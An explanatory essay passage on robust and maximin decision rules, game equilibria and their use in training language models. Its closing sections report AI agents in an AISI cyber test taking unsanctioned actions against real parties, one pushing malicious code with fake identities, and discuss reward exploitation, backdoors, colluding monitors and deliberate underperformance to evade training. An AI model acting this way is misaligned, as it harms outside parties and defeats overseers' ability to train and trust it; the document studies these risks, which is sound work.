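The remaining response is to consider many sets and use experience to choose among them. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that acts for T rounds. In each round, it picks an action, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. An action can be a whole policy for one episode, so the framework includes reinforcement learning.

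Each hypothesis M assigns to every action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. A hypothesis is true if nature always chooses a distribution from the set assigned to the agent's action. Nature may choose differently on every round and react to everything the agent has done. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict how objects move but can only narrow down what people will do.

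The value of a hypothesis is its maximin value, the highest expected reward that some action guarantees if M is true. The learning regret against M is

T · (maximin value of M) − (expected total reward)

for the worst behaviour by nature that M allows. Theorists more often compare the agent with the best single action in hindsight. For some robust decision processes, however, any learner's regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, as Appel and Kosoy note from earlier work.

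The parcel example shows how this handles an unknown radius. Suppose the hypotheses are total-variation balls of radius 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, with maximin values of 16, 13 and 12 before rescaling. If nature always stays within 0.2 but sometimes goes beyond 0.05, the hypotheses with the two larger radii are true. An agent with low learning regret against every true hypothesis will earn an average of at least about 13 in the long run, without being told the radius.

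Their algorithm makes its predictions with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits whenever the market's odds stray from what that hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept straying from a true hypothesis, its bettor would end up with more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the odds must eventually fit that hypothesis. The market also needs a bettor that wagers that rewards will be lower than predicted, because a prediction can fit a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if a route's reward is at least 0.7 under the hypothesis and is actually 0.8, a constant prediction of 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis.

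The program then chooses a mixture of actions that keeps the possible loss small across the hypotheses it can't yet tell apart. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures this loss, and prove that learning regret can grow more slowly than T if a good enough predictor exists and the coefficient shrinks fast enough as predictions improve. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can keep the regret below a fixed power of T with an exponent less than 1. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly.

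For robust decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the learning regret after T episodes is at most about

H · √(S³ A T)

with the total reward in an episode scaled to at most about 1. An earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3, so the new one is better in the long run, which can be very long. With 10 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it overtakes the old bound after about 40 million episodes. For episodes of 10 steps, both bounds then allow a loss of about 0.1 per episode.

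Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for these processes is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether any fast algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T. A fast method exists for a related game, but it works only if the player can see the opponent's moves, and a robot can't see which probabilities nature has chosen.

The guarantee no longer applies when none of the hypotheses is true. The designer can make this less likely by including very weak hypotheses, such as one that specifies only that the tram yields 12 and leaves the other routes unrestricted. This hypothesis is more likely to be true than a detailed model of the city, but it guarantees only 12.

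To find out whether the small ball contains the true world, the robot must try the towpath, where it might sink. The theory assumes that every episode begins from the same starting point, but a robot that has sunk can't begin another episode.

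## What should an agent do when the other players are not out to harm it?

Few of the people around Appel and Kosoy's household robot are trying to lower its return. Their own aims conflict with the robot's only some of the time. When interests are only partly opposed, an agent has to choose between maximin and equilibrium, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game the two coincide.

### One game and two ways to expect 3

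Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, takes the game below from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who discussed the same problem in a 1972 paper with Michael Maschler. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In every cell, one of the players would gain by switching, so the equilibrium has to be mixed. If the column player chooses left with probability q, top is worth 2q + 4(1 − q) to the row player and bottom is worth 6q. Both are worth 3 at q = ½. The same calculation for the column player gives a probability of ½ for top. At the equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is 3.

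The row player can also guarantee itself an expected payoff of 3, whatever the column player does, by choosing top with probability ¾. If it chooses top with probability p, it expects 6 − 4p against left and 4p against right, and both equal 3 at p = ¾. At the equilibrium mix of ½, it expects 4 against left but only 2 against right.

The equilibrium mix makes the column player's two actions equally good, so it depends on the column player's payoffs. The safe mix gives the row player the same payoff in both columns, so it depends only on the row player's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, one player's payoffs are the negative of the other's, so the same mix is both the equilibrium mix and the safe mix. In this game, a column player facing the half-and-half equilibrium mix earns 3 from either action. It would gain nothing and lose nothing by always choosing right, which would hold the row player to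 2.

The safe policies don't form an equilibrium. The column player's safe policy is to choose left a quarter of the time, and a row player who knows this can earn 3.5 by always choosing top.

### Playing the equilibrium

The usual argument for equilibrium is that if a theory recommended anything else to both players, at least one of them could gain by disobeying and would do so. An equilibrium also gives every player at least its maximin value.

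Neither argument helps a player who doesn't know what the other will do. Tennenholtz objects in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* that an equilibrium policy is justified only if the other players are committed to their parts of the same equilibrium. Aumann made a similar point in 1985 about games like the one above, where he found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

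Economists have argued on evolutionary grounds that agents who don't maximise their payoffs will lose out to those who do. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) shows that this isn't generally true of maximin players. A pair of them can do better than a pair of equilibrium players. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow lane. If both yield, each earns 3, and if both push ahead, each earns 2. If one pushes and the other yields, the pusher earns 4 and the other earns 1. A robot can also block the lane, in which case it earns 0 and the other robot earns 1 if it yields or 0 if it pushes. Yielding guarantees at least 1, while pushing and blocking guarantee only 0, so two maximin players both yield and earn 3 each. Two equilibrium players both push and earn 2 each.

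Blocking always earns less than yielding, so a rational robot never blocks, and in the only equilibrium both robots push and earn 2 each. A maximin robot still allows for the other robot blocking. It yields because yielding guarantees it 1 and pushing guarantees 0. Two maximin robots therefore earn 3 each.

In this example, a pushing robot still takes advantage of a yielding one. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give other games in which a maximin player does no worse than an equilibrium player when the two meet, so equilibrium players can't invade a population of maximin players. They prove that whenever one player has at least two actions and the other at least three, there are games where mutual maximin beats every equilibrium for both players, and that this ranking usually survives small changes in the payoffs. But the same is true of games where some equilibrium beats every pair of maximin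 policies, so neither rule is better in general.

### Playing safe, and what it costs

A player needs to know only its own payoffs to use maximin, and linear programming finds a maximin policy quickly. Maximin is a natural choice in what Harsanyi called unprofitable games, where maximin policies give both players as much as the equilibrium does. Harsanyi rejected maximin as a general rule but defended it for these games.

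Tennenholtz proves that, in small games, the payoff a player can guarantee commonly matches its payoff in an equilibrium. In a two-by-two game where neither player has a dominated action and no two of a player's actions ever tie, a player whose safe policy is mixed can guarantee the payoff it gets in some equilibrium. The result fails if the safe policy is a single action. In Tennenholtz's counterexample, the row player earns 100 or 40 from one action and 60 or 50 from the other. It can guarantee 50 but earns 52 in the only equilibrium.

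Competitive safety analysis measures this gap. A policy is C-competitive if its guarantee is at least 1/C of the player's lowest equilibrium payoff, in the limit as the number of players grows. Suppose 100 robots share two charging stations, one supplying 1,200 units of power and the other 600. Each station divides its supply equally among the robots that use it. In equilibrium, about two thirds of the robots go to the fast station, and each robot gets about 18 units. A robot that goes to the fast station with probability 1/3 and the slow one with probability 2/3 averages at least about 16 units, however the others behave. Its average is lowest when the others split about evenly between the stations.

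The ratio of 18 to 16 is 9/8. In large games of this kind, the equilibrium payoff is at most 9/8 of the payoff an agent can guarantee, if the slow station supplies at least half as much as the fast one. For two stations of any speeds, Tennenholtz gives a bound of 4/3 on this ratio. In a first-price auction with uniformly distributed private valuations, a bidder can guarantee about 37% of its equilibrium payoff. But in auctions for advertising slots where every bidder knows the others' valuations, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the number of bidders, so the guarantee is nearly worthless in a large auction.

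These bounds understate how much an agent can lose by playing safe, because they compare the safe policy's payoff with the *lowest* equilibrium payoff. Suppose two robots approach each other on a path, and each earns 10 if both keep left or both keep right, but 0 otherwise. The safe policy is to toss a coin, which guarantees an average of 5. Both robots tossing coins is also an equilibrium, so the safe policy counts as perfectly competitive. But each robot would earn 10 if both followed a convention such as always keeping left.

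### Forecasting the other player

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that a player should treat an opponent like any other uncertain part of the world. The player should use everything it knows about the opponent to assign probabilities to the opponent's actions, then maximise expected utility. In Aumann's game, a row player who thinks left has probability 0.6 should choose bottom, with an expected payoff of 3.6, over top, with 2.8. The player never needs to randomise. It may use equilibrium theory to help set the probabilities, but has no special reason to defer to it.

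Harsanyi replied the same year that this ignores the most important information about a rational opponent, which is that it is also reasoning about the player. He thought the purpose of game theory was to determine which beliefs about a rational opponent are rational. In Aumann's game, any confident forecast gives the opponent a reason to do something else, except at the equilibrium. If the column player expects top, it chooses left. A row player who foresees this chooses bottom, a column player who foresees that chooses right, and the row player's best reply to right is top again.

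Harsanyi's reply assumes that both players are rational and that each knows the other is. Kadane and Larkey regarded this as a question of fact about the particular opponent. Their view seems better for a delivery robot among pedestrians, who are easy to observe and probably don't calculate their best responses to the robot.

Adversarial risk analysis turns their position into a procedure. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced it in 2009 for problems such as counterterrorism. The analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's goals and beliefs, samples many possible opponents, and works out the best action for each. The share of opponents that choose an action is the forecast probability of that action. In Aumann's game, the column player does better with left if it thinks the probability of top is above ½. Suppose the row player thinks this belief is equally likely to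 be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. It then forecasts left with probability 5/6, so its expected payoff is 5 from bottom and 2.33 from top. But if the column player anticipates this reasoning, it chooses right, and the row player gets 0 from bottom. The analyst can model an opponent that models the analyst, but at some point has to stop and assume a distribution.

Programs can also learn forecasts from data. Tennenholtz describes a method that predicts a person's action in one game from their actions in other games and from what other people did. In tests on data from earlier researchers and from nearly 100 new subjects, it outperformed the established models of human play on every data set. The measures included the payoff from best-responding to the forecast. As with any forecast, the method offers no guarantee if the opponent changes its behaviour.

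### When every player also distrusts the model

In a robust Markov game, several agents share an environment and each has its own uncertainty set 𝒫ᵢ of transition models. Player i evaluates a set of policies by

min over P in 𝒫ᵢ of Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ, P)

where Rᵢ is player i's expected return and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. A robust equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can raise its own worst-case return by deviating alone. Each player therefore prepares for the worst transition model, but takes the other players' policies as given.

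*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why players might want a robust equilibrium. In its example, a fisherman chooses between legal and illegal fishing, the police choose whether to patrol, and the fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. The standard equilibrium leads to a lost licence when one parameter of the environment is 0.049, but to no punishment when it is 0.051. The robust equilibrium is the same in both cases.

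Such equilibria exist under fairly mild conditions, but *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proves that finding one can be PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. Nobody knows a fast method for that problem. The result holds even for one-step zero-sum games in which only the rewards are uncertain. The uncertainty breaks the zero-sum structure because the players fear different errors in the rewards. In the game below, the column player pays the row player an amount that neither knows exactly.

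| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | −2 | 1 ± 1 |
| Bottom | 3 ± 1 | −2 ± 2 |

Each player assumes the worst in every cell, which is the lowest possible payment for the row player and the highest for the column player. For example, if the row player chooses top and the column player chooses right, the row player counts on receiving 0 while the column player expects to pay 2. Filling in every cell this way gives Aumann's game with 4 subtracted from every payoff. A zero-sum game with uncertain payments can therefore be as complicated as a game with partly shared interests.

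The robust equilibrium here is again to mix half and half, which prepares the row player for bad payments but not for a column player who always chooses right. If the column player does that, the row player's worst expected payoff is −2. The ¾ mix protects against both, guaranteeing an expected payoff of at least −1. These equilibria are robust to uncertainty about the environment, but each player still depends on the others to play their equilibrium strategies.

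McMahan and colleagues also identify a class of two-player zero-sum games with uncertain rewards that are easier to solve. If the loss from uncertainty is the sum of two terms, each depending on only one player's policy, a program can find a robust equilibrium in polynomial time. For example, if every reward could be off by up to 1, each player's worst case would be 1 lower whatever the two did, so the equilibrium wouldn't change. Their main theorem extends the link between penalties and robustness from single agents to games. The robust equilibria are the ordinary equilibria of a game that subtracts a suitable policy-dependent penalty from each player's reward. Common penalties such as entropy correspond to particular uncertainty sets, so existing methods for games with an entropy bonus already produce policies that are robust in this sense.

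The amount of data needed depends on the kind of equilibrium. With several players, Shi and colleagues' method needs samples in proportion to the product of the players' action counts, which is 100,000 for five players with ten actions each. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this factor to the sum, which is 50. Their method finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. In two-player zero-sum games, it also finds a robust equilibrium with independent policies. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because in their uncertainty set nature moves each player to its worst state with a fixed probability, so the resulting loss doesn't depend on what the players do.

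### Fearing that the other player will deviate

A player can also regard the other's randomness as a risk. It then takes a position between equilibrium and safety. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, let each player score its own mix π by

min over p of [ U(π, p) + (1/τ) · D(p‖q) ] + ε · B(π)

where q is the other player's actual mix and U(π, p) is the expected payoff if the other player used p instead. If the distance D is relative entropy, the bracket is Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule applied to an opponent. A larger τ means more risk aversion. B is a bonus for randomness, and its weight ε represents bounded rationality, the tendency to make mistakes instead of always choosing the best action. A *risk-averse quantal response equilibrium* is a pair of mixes that each score highest against the other.

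In Aumann's game without the bonus, increasing τ moves the players from the equilibrium to their safe mixes.

| τ | Probability of top | Probability of left | Row player's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 2.95 |
| Very large | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.00 |

Risk aversion alone doesn't make these equilibria easy to find, but Mazumdar and colleagues prove that enough risk aversion and bounded rationality together do, whatever the payoffs. If D is relative entropy and B is the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, their condition for two players works out as

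τ₁ε₁ · τ₂ε₂ ≥ 1.

The program gives each of the two players an imaginary adversary that chooses p. All four learn by methods whose average learning regret falls to zero, and the players' average policies then form the equilibrium.

The condition allows τ to grow while ε shrinks, so the players' policies can get arbitrarily close to their safe policies. It doesn't allow both τ and ε to approach zero, which would lead to the ordinary equilibrium. This fits earlier findings that maximin policies are easy to compute and ordinary equilibria are hard to compute.

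Mazumdar and colleagues also compared their equilibria with people's behaviour in 13 laboratory games. In each game, some parameter values that satisfy the condition reproduced the average choices to within 1%. This is weak evidence that people reason this way, because four adjustable parameters were used to match only two frequencies in each game. The match does show that the condition is compatible with realistic behaviour.

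For games with many steps, the program works backwards from the last one, and the players can be averse to risk from the environment as well. Mazumdar and colleagues tested this with two agents on a six-by-six grid beside a cliff, where the agents were more likely to slip when close together. When the agents were more risk-averse, one took a longer route away from the cliff, and the other stayed out of the way and never reached its goal. When they were less risk-averse, both reached their goals by riskier paths, and one waited in a corner for the other to pass. These agents knew the environment's probabilities exactly. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) presents a version that learns action values and provably converges in two-player games with discounted rewards and no fixed end.

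### Which equilibrium?

Both robust Markov games and risk-averse equilibria require each player's policy to suit the others', and several combinations of policies may do so. If two robots learn separately how to pass on a path, one may learn to keep left and the other to keep right. Each has learned its part of a perfect equilibrium, yet they earn 0 when they meet, while either could guarantee an average of 5 by choosing a side with a coin flip. Garrido-Merchán describes this as a gap between central planning and separate action, because separate agents must all select the same best joint action, whereas a planner only has to find one. A larger uncertainty set for the path's surface would not help the robots agree on a side.

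The values that an agent learns can also depend on which equilibrium is selected. *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (Huang, Hai and Haskell, 2019) proves that equilibria exist when players are averse to risk from both the transitions and the other players' randomising. But it notes that different equilibria can give the same state and actions different values. Mazumdar and colleagues' theorem doesn't by itself guarantee a unique equilibrium either.

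When learning does settle on one equilibrium, it may be the worse one. Suppose two robots can lift a heavy crate together and earn 10 each, but a robot that tries alone earns 0. Either can carry small parcels alone for a sure 8. This game has two equilibria, one where both robots lift the crate and one where both carry parcels. A robot should lift only if it thinks the other will lift with probability at least 0.8. Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners with noisy choices tend towards the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. Here that is the one where both carry parcels, because carrying parcels is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either.

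Risk aversion strengthens this tendency. With τ = 1, a robot will lift only if it is more than 99.9% sure that its partner will too. If ε = 1 as well, which just satisfies the condition for easy computation, the randomness bonus prevents either robot from lifting more than 71% of the time, so lifting together is no longer an equilibrium. In the only remaining equilibrium, each robot tries to lift the crate about 11% of the time and earns about 7.2, less than the 8 it could have earned by always carrying parcels.

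## Are language models trained by any of these rules?

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is also a policy. Its situation is a prompt, and its action is an answer. Developers first train the model to predict text and to imitate good answers, which gives a reference model, π_ref. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred ones higher. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the usual assumption is that people prefer y to y′ with probability

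1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

so a lead of one point means that 73% prefer y. The language model then practises on many prompts, and the reward model scores its answers.

The reward model may be wrong about answers that differ from the ones people compared. The people who made the comparisons may not want what other users want. After release, the language model receives prompts that were not in its training data.

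### An average with a penalty

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give the standard objective:

max over π of E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π‖π_ref)

where E averages over the training prompts and the model's own answers, D is relative entropy, and β is the weight of the penalty. Apart from the penalty, this is expected utility, with the training prompts as the prior.

Like the entropy bonus, the penalty makes the objective equal to a worst case over a set of possible errors in the reward. If Δ(y) is the amount by which the reward model overrates answer y, the set contains every Δ for which the average of exp(Δ(y)/β) under the reference model is at most 1. The two streets with uncertain rewards were an example, with β = 1 and a fair coin as the reference model.

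In this set, the reward model can overrate an answer by at most β · log(1/p), where p is the answer's probability under the reference model. At β = 0.01, that is 0.14 points for a one-in-a-million answer and 0.007 for an answer that the reference model gives half the time. The penalty therefore protects mainly against answers that the reference model rarely gives. It offers little protection against flattery if the reference model's answers are already flattering, and none for new prompts or neglected users.

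Too small a penalty leads to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers. They flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, then trained smaller reward models on them. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty weight of 0.2, and the answers were significantly worse than those obtained with several reward models and a smaller penalty. Staying close to the reference model isn't always safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that cautious training on recorded data can make a model exploit reward errors more when it later trains on its own new answers.

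### Caution where reward models disagree

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose the five models score one answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1, and another 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6.6 against 5.8, but the second does better on the lowest score, 5 against 1, and on the variance-penalised score, 5.7 against 2.7 at λ = 0.5.

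In one test, the program generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, but the plain average did not when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation without notably reducing performance.

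Taking the lowest score for each answer is more cautious than maximin over the five reward models, because the worst reward model can differ from answer to answer, just as the worst case in a rectangular set can be chosen separately for each state. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that all three rules are limits or approximations of the entropic risk measure applied to the uncertain reward.

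*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same caution to choosing among several answers, by subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, by using the lowest of several estimates.

An ensemble of reward models doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found such shared errors in *Helping or Herding?*, and the language models still exploited them. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained with different seeds. Coste and colleagues' reward models differed only in fine-tuning, so their set of possible rewards was probably too narrow.

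### The worst-off group

A reward model can also be right on average but wrong about some people. When groups disagree, a single reward model learns the average of their preferences, weighted by the size of each group. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with two groups of simulated users. The reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42%, worse than a coin toss, when the other group was ten times as large.

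Their alternative sorts users into groups by their choices and trains a reward model r_u for each group u. It then maximises

min over u of E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · D(π‖π_ref)

by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and taking a training step for that group. This is maximin, but the groups all exist at once, so the rule expresses fairness between people and not caution about which world is real. Harsanyi's article was about this use of maximin.

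The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the 7-billion-parameter model it started from. Each cell shows the two groups' results.

| Pair of groups | Worst-off group | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

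The maximin models appear to have trained on equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. In that comparison, the lower of the two results is 1 to 6 points higher with maximin. Each figure has a sampling error of about 7 points because there were only 50 test prompts. GPT-4 also both imitated the users and judged the answers.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the method does poorly when the worst-off group is small. In their test, that group's results came close to the majority's only when its share reached about 20%. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is inaccurate. Their version learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and it raised the win rate by up to 20%. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also keeps the groups' rewards separate during training and reports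 smaller gaps between groups.

Another problem is that comparisons reveal only the differences between a group's scores, however much data is collected. Suppose one group scores a long answer 2 and a short one 0, while another scores them 0 and 1. Ignoring the penalty, a model trained for maximin gives the long answer a third of the time. Adding 1 to both of the second group's scores fits the comparisons equally well, but the model then gives the long answer two thirds of the time. Under minimax regret, it gives the long answer two thirds of the time in both cases. Chakraborty and colleagues train for maximin, although they measure a group's loss as regret in their theorem about single reward models.

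### Preferences as a game

Some preferences don't fit any reward model. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, avoids scores by making two policies compete. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the first player's payoff as

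Prob(people prefer π₁'s answer to π₂'s) − β · D(π₁‖π_ref) + β · D(π₂‖π_ref).

The second player tries to lower this payoff, so an equilibrium policy is also a maximin policy. Without the penalties, the equilibrium policy in the example gives each answer a third of the time, and no rival policy can win more than half of the comparisons against it. With the penalties, the game has a single quantal response equilibrium, in which both players have the same policy, so one network can play both sides. The penalties also counteract the cycling that kept other training games from converging.

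The equilibrium protects against rival policies but can still neglect a minority. If 60% of people prefer A to B and these are the only possible answers, the equilibrium without penalties is always to answer A.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, was running a cybersecurity challenge. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI found nothing outside the scope of the test in 112 runs, and counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in the other ten. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

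The average is 0.16 such actions per run, but two of the seven models took all of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. If each action subtracts one point, the mean score is −0.16, while CVaR over the worst 10% of runs is −1.6. This scoring still treats a minor breach and an attempted attack as equally bad.

These figures don't give the rate to expect in ordinary use. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents used. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*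 (2026) reported on 4 August that a second testing organisation had found models trying to compromise outside systems.

### Training for the tail

A developer who wants to avoid rare failures could train the model to maximise the CVaR of its reward. This helps only if the reward model gives the worst answers low scores, because CVaR ignores bad answers that score highly. The method also uses data inefficiently, since at α = 0.01 only about five answers in a batch of 500 affect the CVaR estimate.

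Horwitz and colleagues apply risk measures to the preference game instead. Suppose one answer beats half of the opponent's answers with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, while a second answer beats all of them with probability 0.55. The first has the better average, 0.6, but the second has the better CVaR at α = ½, 0.55 compared with 0.3. One network can still play both sides, and training provably converges if β is large enough compared with the distortion from the risk measure. Estimating risk from a few sampled answers causes a bias, which Horwitz and colleagues track and subtract. In a small test game with 15 samples per step, this cut the remaining squared error by a factor of about 50.

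They then trained language models on a public set of comparisons labeled for harm. A model won a comparison only if its answer was both preferred and safer. The table shows the average win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts for models trained with the same basic algorithm.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
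| Entropic, τ = 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

Horwitz and colleagues describe the result as robustness without a loss of average performance. The best version leads in every column of the table, but the other three fall below ordinary training on both sets of harmful prompts. Each result uses 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is about a dozen. On random prompts, the 10-point lead comes with error margins of 9.5 and 12.3. The training also made the model averse to variation in the opponent's answers, whereas the test measured variation between prompts.

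### An attacker and a defender

Safety training can also set a model against a real adversary. In attacker-defender self-play, one model writes prompts to elicit harmful answers, and another learns to respond safely while remaining useful on ordinary requests. Both keep learning, so the defender faces new attacks instead of a fixed list. This is RARL with prompts instead of physical forces, and it approximates maximin over the prompts the attacker can find.

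A falling success rate for the attacker doesn't prove that the defender is safe, since some of KataGo's defences held only against familiar attacks. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the research agenda of its Alignment Project, notes that adversarial training has sometimes made backdoors worse. These are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present.

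### What developers use and what AISI asks for

Of these rules, only the average with a penalty is well documented in released systems. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The experiments on worst-off groups, cautious ensembles and risk-averse games all used research models. Developers rarely publish the full training objective of their newest models, so some developers may use these methods without saying so. Released models also depend on protections outside the training objective, such as the filters that AISI switched off for its test.

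The Alignment Project's questions concern models that may act strategically. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks how to design incentives for an AI system when nobody knows everything it can do. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that paying an agent a fixed share of what it produces gives the employer the best guarantee in that situation. But his proof assumes that no action could do the employer severe harm, and AISI wants a result without that assumption. AISI also asks how to stop AI systems that monitor each other from colluding, and which kind of equilibrium applies to programs that can make binding commitments, for instance by revealing their code.

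For reinforcement learning, AISI asks whether randomness could make a model safer when a task has many correct solutions. A model with a hidden aim could pick a correct solution that also serves that aim, such as working code that is easy to attack later. Forcing it to choose at random would make this harder. AISI wants researchers to test methods including entropy bonuses and relative-entropy penalties.

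In exploration hacking, a model deliberately performs below its ability so that training won't change it. To detect this, AISI suggests holding one player in a training game fixed and training its opponent further. If the fixed player's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the opponent wasn't holding back. The test resembles a measurement of exploitability and has a similar weakness, because an opponent that keeps holding back during the extra training would also pass.
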